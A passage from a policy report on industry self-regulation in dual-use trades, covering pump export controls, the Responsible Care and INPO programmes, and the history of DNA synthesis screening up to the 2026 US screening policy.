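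Hund and Weise suggest using banks and insurers, because almost every manufacturer needs a loan or a policy at some point. A lender could ask about a company's export checks before approving a loan. The risk would be difficult to price exactly because nobody can say how likely a nuclear incident is, so they recommend a rough judgement. They also see a weakness in relying on large customers, because a manufacturer may ignore a supplier's bad conduct if replacing the supplier would cost more than keeping it.

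### Refusals that nobody sees

Customers may read about a sale that went wrong, but they rarely hear about one that a company refused. A company could publicise its refusals, but naming a rejected customer might provoke the kind of retaliation that India threatened. Certificates and audits can show customers that a company has a good system, but they are less useful for showing how often it refuses profitable, lawful orders.

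Concern for reputation therefore works mostly through fear of exposure, and exposure can take years. Inspectors found Leybold's welders in Iraq only after a war. In the pump example, if only one suspicious sale in a hundred became public, the scandal would have to cost the seller more than 5,000 in future profits for refusal to be more profitable. A company that has just been through a scandal probably rates the chance of exposure much higher than one that has never had trouble.

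### What governments know about buyers

A company that wants to protect its reputation still has to work out which orders are dangerous. Leybold had trouble getting reliable, current information about buyers from the German and US governments. It found that neither had a central database of front companies, and that much of what they knew was classified. The Wisconsin Project's *The U.S. Could Learn from Germany’s New Export Controls* explains that the US Commerce Department kept its list of risky buyers secret to protect intelligence sources and avoid diplomatic protests. The department warned a few exporters privately but left most exporters to guess.

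Britain published a list of risky buyers in Iran, but that was the only such list it gave exporters as of 2013, according to the Arms Control Association's *How the Private Sector Can Do More to Prevent Illicit Trade*. Published names also go out of date quickly. For example, Li Fang Wei, a Chinese supplier to Iran's missile programme, used at least 13 company names and eight personal aliases.

Without good information about individual customers, Leybold relied heavily on which country they were in. This was a blunt test, and it led Leybold to refuse to sell Soreq spare parts because of Israel's position on inspections, regardless of how the pumps were being used. Treaty membership alone would also have been a poor guide, because Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections while secretly working on a bomb. Leybold treated Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea as sensitive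 even though all four belonged to the treaty. Western governments had warned companies about these countries, so even Leybold's unusually strict private policy depended partly on what officials were willing to say.

Governments want to know about suspicious enquiries, but Hobbs and Young report that companies typically discard them. One American whom Hund and colleagues interviewed deleted most such requests because the government's follow-up was so burdensome. Like Hund and Seward, Hobbs and Young propose that companies report anonymously through an independent body, much as British banks share information about fraud. Project Alpha, a British government-funded group at King's College London, has tried something similar. In its first two years it worked with more than 300 firms and trade bodies, collecting suspicious enquiries and publishing guidance.

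Competition limits how much companies will share. Another American interviewee's company often received identical suspicious requests at different offices within hours of each other, so the interviewee regularly warned colleagues about them, but had no interest in helping competitors avoid fines. US law may also prevent officials from giving companies some kinds of intelligence, according to Olson and colleagues. A clearing house could tell a supplier that five other firms had received the same odd enquiry, but it might not be able to say that an intelligence agency already knew who had sent it.

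## Does the threat of regulation make self-regulation work?

An industry that expects an expensive law may offer to police itself, hoping to avoid it. Companies usually know when legislators are considering a law, whereas customers may never hear about a bad sale. The threat of a law can also work before any disaster has happened, unlike the backlash in the pump example, which v. Engelhardt and Maurer judged a poor substitute for liability.

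### What a threat can buy

An industry that cares only about money will accept voluntary measures that would prevent a mandatory rule if C(v) ≤ p × C(m), where C(v) is the cost of the measures, C(m) is what the rule would cost the industry, and p is the chance that the rule will pass if the industry does nothing. For example, if the rule would cost 100 and has a 30% chance of passing, doing nothing has an expected cost of 30, so the industry will accept voluntary measures that cost up to 30.

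The formula applies only if the measures remove the threat completely. If they only cut the chance of a law from 30% to 20%, they save the industry an expected 10, so it will spend at most 10 on them.

Even in the better case, the industry spends at most 30 where the law would have made it spend 100. The public may lose a smaller share of the protection, because companies that choose their own methods can start with the cheapest. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports that the American chemical industry's trade association has argued along these lines. If the cheapest measures were certain to give 40% of the law's protection, they would protect the public better on average than a 30% chance of the law. But legislators who have the votes to pass the law would get more protection by passing it.

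The threat also fades. If legislators lose interest and the chance of a law drops to 5%, the most the industry will spend drops from 30 to 5. A factory that has already installed equipment to clean its exhaust gases will probably keep using it, because it has already spent most of the money. But nearly all of the cost of checking customers is staff time and lost orders, so a pump maker can avoid most of the further cost by stopping the checks.

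A threat to regulate the whole industry also does not determine which firms will pay to avert it. Suppose ten equal firms face a 30% chance of a law that would cost each of them 10, so each has an expected cost of 3. Joining a voluntary programme costs 2, and legislators will drop the bill if at least seven firms join. When exactly seven have joined, each has a reason to stay, because leaving would save 2 but restore the expected cost of 3. The other three avoid the law without paying anything. Lenox describes theoretical work by Segerson and Dawson with a similar result, in which some firms sustain a programme although others free-ride.

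Getting seven firms out of ten to join might be a good result when the problem is pollution, but a buyer looking for pumps can go to the other three. Legislators could insist that all ten join, and in this example every firm would then have a reason to do so. However, one trader with little to lose from the law could wreck the programme by staying out.

### When voluntary action forestalls a law

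Companies can use voluntary measures to deter campaigns for a stricter law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a contest in which the public finds political action burdensome. In the model, voluntary measures make the industry's opponents better off, so they have less to gain from campaigning.

Suppose a law would be worth 80 to the public, and campaigning for it would cost 30. If the industry does nothing, the public campaigns and gains 50 overall. If the industry first adopts measures worth 51 to the public, the law would add only 29, less than the campaign would cost, so the public doesn't campaign. The public ends up with 51 instead of 50, and the industry avoids a law that might have cost it much more.

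The public benefits only if it judges the measures correctly. If it thinks the measures are worth 51 when they are worth 20, it gives up a campaign that would have left it 30 better off. Refusals of suspicious orders are especially easy to overvalue because outsiders cannot count them. The people in danger may also have no say. The Kurds whom Iraq attacked with mustard gas could not vote in the countries whose companies supplied it, so an industry there could have satisfied its critics at home without protecting the Kurds.

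Fairly weak self-regulation can be enough to satisfy critics. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. The experiments measured what people wanted, so they can't show how often a modest programme has stopped a real bill from passing.

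Maxwell and colleagues also studied actual pollution, using growth in conservation group membership to measure the threat of regulation. They found that a greater threat led firms to release less toxic pollution. This supports the basic model, but conservation groups can also sue companies and organise boycotts, so membership growth may reflect more than the chance of a new law.

Self-regulation sometimes ends up as law. Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* reviews six attempts by scientists or companies to govern a risky technology themselves. In one, the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA research (combining genes from different organisms), largely to avoid regulation by outsiders. The US National Institutes of Health then made the conference's recommendations a condition of its funding. Loke found that after such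 efforts, governments usually developed the rules further and made them formal. The review is informal and covers only six cases, but it suggests that a voluntary code can be a starting point for regulation as well as a way to avoid it.

### What Responsible Care's members did

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme offers the best measurements of how companies behave after promising to regulate themselves. The American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. According to Lenox, the association said it adopted the programme partly to avoid government intervention.

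Every member had to sign up to six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures but set no pollution targets. A firm could meet the pollution code by redesigning a production line or using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short by the time of the first large study.

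That study, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used the Toxic Release Inventory, to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals each year. It covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About a third of the plants belonged to members of Responsible Care. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

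The members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between firms, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but that test had limited power to detect a difference because few firms joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about saying the programme had made pollution worse, and more confident that it had not made members improve faster than other firms.

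The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same years, so the association could truthfully have claimed great progress even though its members were improving no faster than before the programme. Non-members, however, improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn activists' attention to the firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss some of the programme's benefit.

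Firms that find pollution hard to reduce may be the most eager to join, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods relied on the fact that a company joins for all its plants at once. If pressure on a plant in New Jersey leads its owner to join, the owner's plant in Louisiana becomes a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. They could then compare such plants with similar plants whose owners had not joined.

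They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of typical decline. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants, and only some of its calculations showed that membership raised pollution relative to plant size, by 7% to 9%. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

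Membership could increase pollution by protecting companies from lawsuits and activists. A member that is sued can argue that it followed the industry's accepted practice, and activists may target other companies instead. A protected company has less reason to spend money on reducing pollution, and the dirtiest companies have the most to gain from the protection. Lenox, drawing on research with King and with Jennifer Nash, reports that a few large, cleaner firms joined Responsible Care but that members tended to be dirtier. Small firms and those with only a little chemical production mostly stayed out and let the members pay for the industry's reputation.

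Other voluntary programmes have done better. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial academic debate in which some studies found such programmes quite effective in reducing pollution. The results for Responsible Care also come from its weakest period. By 2002 the industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and a mandatory security programme that outsiders had to verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The outside checks that Hund and Elkhamri described in 2005 were therefore quite new. The earlier results are strong evidence against a code that lets companies grade themselves, but they provide little evidence about one with independent audits.

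### Who keeps a promise to police itself?

Research on American air pollution rules helps explain why some companies keep such promises. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied a US Environmental Protection Agency policy that reduces penalties for companies that monitor themselves and report their own violations, much as BIS does for exporters. Facilities that committed to monitoring themselves had fewer accidents and other abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. But both effects appeared only among facilities that already had clean records. Toffel and Short found no evidence of improvement among those with a history of violations.

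This can still help a regulator with few inspectors spend less time on good facilities and more on bad ones. It offers much less hope that a bad company will reform if it is invited to monitor itself.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 on facilities covered by the Clean Air Act to study when companies followed through on a commitment to regulate themselves. Companies were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor records were less likely to follow through.

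The result about explicit threats doesn't contradict the basic model, in which a bigger threat produces more voluntary action, because the model only predicts what an industry will agree to. A company that makes a promise to get rid of a threat may do as little as it can once the threat is gone. Close inspection keeps the pressure on afterwards. The companies that committed without a threat may also have been more conscientious to begin with, so removing threats would not necessarily make the others more sincere. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement.

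Export officials would find this kind of surveillance harder. An air inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney, but an official who visits a pump maker and reads its procedures and records of completed sales will learn little about a suspicious enquiry that a salesman answered by telephone.

### Why the nuclear operators are a special case

People who think self-regulation can work often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American nuclear operators founded it in 1979 after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. Its teams inspect members' plants and rate how well they run. In a 1994 study discussed by King and Lenox, Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

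The operators had an unusually direct interest in one another's safety. Another serious accident could have turned the public and the government against every reactor in the country. US law also requires all reactor operators to contribute if an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. The two pump makers faced a shared backlash too, but each could still gain overall by taking the suspicious order. A nuclear operator could save some money on maintenance by neglecting safety, but it risked losing its own very expensive plant.

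INPO's inspections gave nuclear operators better information than Responsible Care's self-assessments gave chemical companies. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer has considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums, so a poor rating can cost an operator money even if nothing goes wrong. The operators also had less to lose by helping one another, because government regulation limited competition between them.

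INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored INPO's inspectors therefore risked losing the right to run its reactor. In the basic model's terms, an individual plant that misbehaved faced a high chance of government action, whether or not Congress was still interested in nuclear safety. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may generally need sanctions imposed by "informed outsiders".

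INPO's own effect is hard to measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in their draft that nearly all the firms in a concentrated industry tend to join such a programme at about the same time, so researchers have no similar group of non-members for comparison. The NRC was also tightening its own rules after Three Mile Island. The case for INPO rests on a detailed history, which makes it less well established than the case against the early Responsible Care, which rests on evidence from thousands of plants.

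### How far do pollution and reactors resemble weapons-related trade?

Pollution adds up across an industry, so self-regulation helps even when only some companies comply. If eight of ten equal plants cut their emissions by half, total emissions fall by 40%, even if the other two change nothing. But if eight of ten pump makers refuse to sell to a weapons buyer, they only delay the purchase, because the buyer can go to the other two.

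Reactor safety is a closer comparison because one bad plant can cause a disaster. But no one chooses where an accident happens, so improvements at some plants reduce the overall risk even if the others stay the same. Suppose each of 50 plants has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is about 5%, and it falls to about 3% if 40 of the plants halve their risk. By contrast, a weapons buyer who knows which ten of 50 suppliers haven't improved can go to one of them, and the other 40 firms' efforts don't reduce his chance of success.

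A voluntary programme may help a buyer who wants to avoid scrutiny find suppliers that haven't joined. Chemical companies join Responsible Care partly so that the public knows they belong. If pump makers published a similar list of members, the buyer could use it to see which companies to avoid. Keeping the list secret would prevent this, but members would lose much of the reputational benefit that might have persuaded them to join.

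Outsiders can also measure pollution and reactor performance far better than they can measure how often suppliers refuse suspicious orders. King and Lenox studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate rules on public reporting, and thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many others. No inventory records how many suspicious orders each supplier fills. Chemical companies could neglect their promises even while publishing their emissions every year, so suppliers whose bad sales stay hidden for a decade have even less reason to keep their own promises.

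Suppliers may also be more willing to restrain themselves when weapons are involved. Cutting pollution costs a chemical company money every day, whereas an ordinary manufacturer receives few orders from weapons programmes and can afford to lose them. People may feel more strongly about helping to build a bomb than about emissions from a factory. In 1939 and 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard and others persuaded colleagues not to publish nuclear research that Germany could use. Loke found no sign that they were trying to avoid regulation. But their field was small and they had the support of scientific journals that could hold papers back, while a foreign buyer of pumps does not have to go through any such gatekeeper.

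A threat of regulation may do more good if governments use it to make suppliers report suspicious enquiries as well as refuse them. Reports can alert officials even when some firms stay out of the programme.

A body like INPO for dual-use suppliers would also need to know who the suppliers are. The NRC always knows whom to inspect because a reactor stays in one place and cannot operate without a licence. A pump reseller, however, can register a trading company, fill one order and close the company before inspectors learn that it exists.

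## How well did DNA suppliers police themselves?

Companies that make DNA to order are easier to find than pump resellers. In 2010 only about 50 of them made gene-length pieces, mostly in the United States, Germany and China, according to Jonathan Tucker's article *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology. A scientist entered a sequence on a supplier's website, paid by credit card and received the DNA by express mail. Laboratories used it to study disease and develop vaccines, but in 2002 researchers in New York State had shown that synthetic DNA could also be used to make live poliovirus. No country required suppliers to screen their orders, even when *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* appeared in 2024. For more than 20 years the screening was mostly the industry's own idea, which makes DNA synthesis the closest case of a whole dual-use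 industry policing itself.

### How a company screens an order

A DNA sequence is a string written in four chemical letters. Screening software compares the sequence a customer orders, and the proteins it could produce, with databases of known genomes and proteins. If the closest match is a dangerous virus, bacterium or toxin, usually one on a government control list, the software flags the order. Many flags are false alarms because harmless and dangerous microbes share ordinary genes.

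The company also checks the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* recommends that suppliers verify the identity of every customer and the legitimacy of anyone ordering a sequence of concern. To check identity, staff can compare the name with government lists of banned buyers and look for warning signs, such as a post office box in place of a street address. Legitimacy is harder to establish. *Emerging Policy Issues in Synthetic Biology* suggests consulting trusted contacts who know the researcher, or asking the researcher's institution to monitor the experiment and report the results.

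A human expert then decides whether to accept a flagged order, investigate the customer further or reject it. If serious doubts remain, the company can refuse the order and alert the authorities, which in the United States means the FBI. In July 2009, a Japanese government laboratory asked Blue Heron Biotechnology, a supplier in Washington State, for about 30% of the genome of Lujo virus, a cause of haemorrhagic fever discovered only the year before. The match was real, so the decision depended on who wanted the DNA and why. Blue Heron judged the order legitimate and filled it.

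The expert's time is a large part of the cost. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year and its software flags 1% of them. If each flag takes an hour to resolve, the company needs 1,000 hours of expert work a year. If more sensitive software flags 4%, it needs 4,000 hours, or at least two full-time specialists, and they spend nearly all the extra time checking honest customers.

### The first industry groups

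Blue Heron was one of the first companies to screen. At first it checked only its customers, but after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001 it agreed to test software that compared orders with the genomes of dangerous pathogens. By the mid-2000s many American and European suppliers were screening orders in some way, though a few refused to.

In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a short piece of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible, and wrote that many suppliers did not always screen orders. That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed the International Consortium for Polynucleotide Synthesis. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the founders wanted both to prevent misuse and to influence regulation. They particularly disliked a 2004 US law that made unauthorised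 synthesis of the smallpox virus punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one used in smallpox vaccine, and suppliers feared that filling an ordinary order might help someone commit a serious crime.

The consortium worked with the FBI on a system for companies to report suspicious orders, and it was ready in October 2007. But the consortium relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive.

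Five German companies had meanwhile formed the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB). They agreed not to compete on biosecurity and in 2008 circulated a draft code of conduct. Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis* (2009) describes the final version, which required a human expert to assess any sequence associated with a pathogen. If the expert confirmed the risk, the supplier had to decline the order unless the customer was legitimate and could show that the research was benign.

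### Why the cheaper standard lost

In the summer of 2009 the two largest gene suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and Geneart of Germany, proposed to do without the expert. Software would check every order against a list of dangerous sequences, which the companies would update often. This would be faster and cheaper, but it would miss threats not on the list. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war".

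The biggest suppliers withdrew their proposal by September, which suggests that cost was not decisive, since otherwise they should have been able to lower the rest of the industry to their standard. They then held secret meetings with other large suppliers, and in November DNA2.0, Geneart, Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the founding statement from ATUM (DNA2.0's later name), claims that the five represented about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Their protocol kept the human expert and was otherwise almost the same as the German-led code.

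Other companies' existing habits probably help explain this. Critics pointed out that the automated standard was weaker than what many suppliers were already doing. Geneart itself and Blue Heron both told Scientific American that their practices differed little from the IASB code. A company that already employs experts loses little from a rule requiring them, but it could lose business if a large competitor stops employing them.

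The evidence about customers is mixed. Tucker wrote in 2010 that AstraZeneca already required its DNA suppliers to follow the screening guidelines, but Maurer found that the company avoided endorsing any particular level of effort. Both accounts could be true if AstraZeneca required screening but not a human expert, though its policy would then not have settled the main dispute, which was whether screening needed one.

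Some executives also seem to have believed in screening. Blue Heron started screening in 2001, when no law or industry code required it. The statements that accompanied the new consortium are weaker evidence, since a company that didn't care about bioterrorism would probably have said the same things. DNA2.0 had proposed dropping human review a few months before its president declared that the company would not tolerate misuse of the technology. Geneart's chief executive gave a more commercial reason, that the industry's growth depended on "an impeccable safety record".

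The threat of regulation only partly explains why suppliers policed themselves. American officials were preparing voluntary guidance at the time, and the draft they published eight days after the consortium's launch was weaker than either industry standard.

The large suppliers accepted the cost of human review but not outside control. Blue Heron and Geneart refused to sign the IASB code because it left important technical decisions to an expert group that did not answer to the companies. The IASB had written its code openly and let any interested firm take part. The five founders of the new consortium wrote theirs in private, and smaller suppliers worried that they would have no say in later changes.

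The IASB also planned to certify suppliers every year and was considering sending them fake orders to see whether they caught dangerous sequences. The new consortium's founding statement covers sequence screening, customer screening, record keeping, refusal and reporting, and compliance with the law, but it does not mention audits or test orders. It says only that members "reserve the right" to refuse an order or notify the authorities, although Tucker describes both as duties when a closer check of the customer gives grounds for suspicion.

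### Official guidance in 2010 and 2023

A US advisory board had recommended in 2006 that the government require suppliers to screen, and that federally funded scientists buy only from those that did. The officials who took up the recommendation chose voluntary guidance instead. They worried that binding rules would obstruct research, put American suppliers at a disadvantage and be hard to change as the technology developed.

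In guidance issued in October 2010, the Department of Health and Human Services asked suppliers to flag an order if the sequence was closer to an agent on a US control list than to anything else. This method left out some dangerous viruses that were not listed. At a workshop on the draft, one participant had warned that companies which favoured cheap screening would adopt the official method, and that competition would then force others to follow. The department kept the method, partly because nobody could yet reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would be dangerous.

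Suppliers do not seem to have raced to the bottom. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a US research organisation, found that voluntary compliance with the guidance was widespread. The consortium's 2017 protocol covered a larger number of dangerous agents than the official guidance and had human experts interpret ambiguous matches. Earlier, v. Engelhardt and Maurer had treated private rules stronger than official US policy as something economists needed to explain.

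The government started reviewing its guidance in 2018, let the review lapse, restarted it in 2020 and published a new version in October 2023.

| | US guidance, 2010 | Consortium protocol, 2017 | US guidance, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Double-stranded DNA | Synthetic genes | DNA and RNA of 50 letters or more |
| Sequences to look for | Agents on US control lists | Agents on US, Australia Group and other national lists | Listed agents, plus harmful sequences from unlisted organisms |
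| Who should act | DNA makers | Member companies | DNA makers, resellers, equipment makers, laboratories and users |
| How long to keep records | 8 years | 8 years | 3 years, or 8 if possible |

Both versions of the guidance were voluntary, even for scientists spending federal money. But American rules already restricted who could possess the genomes of some dangerous viruses, and exporters needed licences to send certain genetic material abroad. A company that shipped such DNA to the wrong customer could be liable even though no law required it to screen the order. Existing law therefore gave careful suppliers a reason to screen, and it deserves some of the credit for their voluntary checks.

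### How much of the market screened?

The usual estimate still puts consortium members at about 80% of the market. NTI concludes that about one in five orders probably goes unscreened.

That conclusion is uncertain. According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), nobody knows what share of commercially produced synthetic DNA is screened, and the 80% figure is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium's own estimate of its members' share of production capacity. Some companies outside the consortium may screen, and members may exempt some of their products. The estimate has hardly changed since 2009, although the industry has grown a great deal.

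A figure based on production capacity can leave out many sellers. *India's DNA synthesis landscape* (Namdeo and Ameneiros, 2026) reports that more than 700 companies worldwide now sell, resell or distribute custom DNA. Of those that make it in their own country, 111 are in the United States, 77 in China and 31 in India. None of the Indian companies belongs to the consortium, and survey responses suggest that they generally don't screen sequences. Some of the DNA sold in India comes from large American suppliers, which may already have screened the order. The total of 700 includes many resellers, so it is not directly comparable with Tucker's 50 gene makers.

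Center for Health Security (2025) reports that some companies, including some in the United States, skip screening to save money. Tucker had argued that suppliers had little reason to do so, because screening was cheap compared with their other costs, so skipping it would not let a company undercut its competitors by much, and because the illicit market was too small to keep a rogue supplier in business. That argument implied that the two pump makers were a poor guide to how DNA suppliers would behave.

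Both may have been right when they wrote. The price of making DNA kept falling, while experts did not become cheaper. When the US government asked for comments in 2020, respondents said that screening had become a much larger share of the cost of making short pieces of DNA. Jason Gammack, chief executive of the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, now complains that a supplier that skips screening may win the order (Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). Ansa has an interest in this complaint, because Gammack is arguing for a law that would impose the same cost on its competitors, but the complaint is consistent with the 2020 comments.

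Screening could deter some buyers even if not every supplier does it. Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* argues that screening by roughly 80% of suppliers would meaningfully reduce the risk if buyers cannot tell which ones screen. The consortium lists its members on its website, so buyers can identify some of the suppliers that screen. But a supplier not on the list may also screen, so a buyer who chooses one cannot be sure of avoiding a check.

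### Same protocol, different checks

For *Screening State of Play* (2024), Kane and Parker interviewed 18 organisations in late 2023: the consortium, 14 of its members and three others. They had approached 56, but most declined, dropped out or never replied. They think the companies that took part were probably among the most responsible, so practice across the industry is likely to be worse than their results suggest.

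Even these companies differed considerably in what they screened. The consortium's protocol required members to screen sequences of 200 letters or more. Six members used that threshold, while the others set a lower one or screened everything they received. Shorter sequences match more harmless organisms by chance, so the companies that went further accepted more false alarms, and more work, than the protocol required. Most established members said screening had a noticeable cost, but many thought it reasonable compared with the consequences of making something dangerous.

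They were much less thorough in checking whether their screening worked. Only seven of the organisations evaluated their procedures, typically by running known dangerous sequences through the software or having someone they trusted try to get past it. Several of the others thought this unnecessary because people reviewed the flagged orders. But people who review only flagged orders won't see a dangerous order that the software missed.

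The consortium tested a company's screening when it joined but did not require another test after that. One supplier in Germany said the authorities there audited it, sometimes without warning, but this is the only government inspection Kane and Parker mention. Only two consortium members were willing to share their full procedures. Outsiders therefore had little way to tell careful members from careless ones, which was also the weakness of the early Responsible Care programme.

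Reporting was worse. Sixteen years after the first consortium and the FBI set up their channel, only four of the 18 organisations said with certainty that company policy was to report suspicious orders to the FBI. The consortium also had a system through which members could warn one another about suspicious orders and people, but its use was optional and only one member mentioned it unprompted. In 2004 George Church, a Harvard geneticist, had proposed a more ambitious clearing house that would look for related orders at other suppliers and contact the police.

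Many companies said they had no formal procedure for reporting orders because they had never needed one. Those that had reported an order had done so only once or twice. The lack of a procedure is understandable, but it means that an employee who receives a company's first alarming order will have to work out whom to call.

### What the test purchases found

In October 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to buy disguised DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. One of the researchers told the US Senate that 36 of the 38 suppliers they ordered from shipped the DNA (Esvelt (2024)). Epstein and colleagues report that 12 of the 38 belonged to the consortium. Since only two suppliers did not ship, at least ten members must have filled the order.

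The consortium called the study misleading. It argued that the suppliers knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. Esvelt described a customer with no evident need for the material. These accounts are hard to reconcile without the companies' records. If the consortium is right, the test is weaker evidence of how its members would treat a stranger. But it would mean that a link to a famous university was enough to settle their doubts, and that would offer little protection against a malicious customer who works at one.

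The test measured how suppliers dealt with a buyer who was trying to avoid detection, as a competent attacker presumably would. It does not show that 95% of suppliers would fill an undisguised order for a dangerous virus, because standard screening should flag one. In the earlier search example, the buyer had to find the two suppliers in ten who would sell to anyone. Here the buyer could have used almost any supplier, including companies that had promised to screen, so persuading the remaining 20% of the market to adopt the same checks would not have solved the problem.

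The effect of the industry's years of screening on less careful buyers is harder to judge. By 2010 Blue Heron had detected many pathogen sequences but had not identified any malicious customers. Screening may have deterred such people, there may have been very few of them, or they may have gone unnoticed. Some biosecurity specialists also stress that buying DNA is only the first step in a difficult process and that there are other ways to obtain a pathogen. The lack of a known attack using commercial DNA is therefore weak evidence of how well suppliers screened.

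The companies acted long before governments did. Blue Heron was screening sequences about nine years before the first US guidance, and the large suppliers agreed on a common protocol while officials were still drafting theirs. Companies in the nuclear and chemical trades of the 1980s did nothing comparable. Yet in October 2023 a determined buyer could still choose from dozens of suppliers, and every company that shipped the influenza DNA acted legally.

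## Why is DNA screening turning from a voluntary practice into a requirement?

Six months after suppliers shipped disguised influenza DNA to the MIT researchers, the US government began using its research budget to make suppliers screen. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released a screening framework in April 2024. According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, part of the US health department, scientists with federal life-science grants could buy synthetic DNA and RNA, or the benchtop machines that print them, only from companies that followed the framework. A supplier that ignored it broke no law but stood to lose its federally funded customers.

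President Biden requested OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) in an executive order on AI, and the framework is presented as a way to manage AI's risks. Officials seem to have acted more out of worry about what AI might help people make than in response to misconduct by any DNA company.

### Taking suppliers at their word

The framework relied on companies to vouch for their own compliance. A maker of benchtop machines could qualify by posting a statement on its website, or by giving one to the customer and the funding agency, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024). DNA suppliers made similar statements. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* is three sentences long. In it, the company "self-attests" that it complies and promises to update the statement if anything changes, but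 doesn't describe how it screens. The company may have screened very well, but a careless supplier could have posted the same statement.

Suppliers also chose their own screening software, but they had to use standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, where these existed. They had to check every stretch of 200 letters in an order, with changes due in October 2026 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025)).

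The framework took effect in late April 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace it within 90 days, to make screening "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable", according to a Rutgers University notice quoting the order. The order also toughened the terms of federal life-science grants. Violators could lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for more for up to five years, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises government documents. OSTP missed its deadline by 15 months, leaving laboratories in the meantime with a rule that was already due to be revised or replaced.

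### What the November 2026 policy requires

The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also called NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026. (Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA.) NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that anyone who receives federal life-science money, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The health department will publish the list of these suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the research-training company CITI Program.

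Suppose a university virologist wants a gene 900 letters long. Under the new policy, the virologist must choose a supplier from the list. The supplier verifies the customer's identity and submits the order to a "screener", a service or program that NIST has tested, as it must for every order of 50 letters or more. The screener looks for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, using a list and method that NIST maintains. If the screener flags the order, it reports this directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve. The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years.

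Kane and Parker found in 2023 that few suppliers had a firm policy of telling the FBI about suspicious orders. Direct reporting addresses this weakness because employees will no longer have to decide whether to make the first call. But the supplier in the earlier example, with 1,000 flagged orders a year, would send 1,000 reports, nearly all about honest scientists, so the FBI will need a quick way to sort them. NIST is supposed to standardise the procedure.

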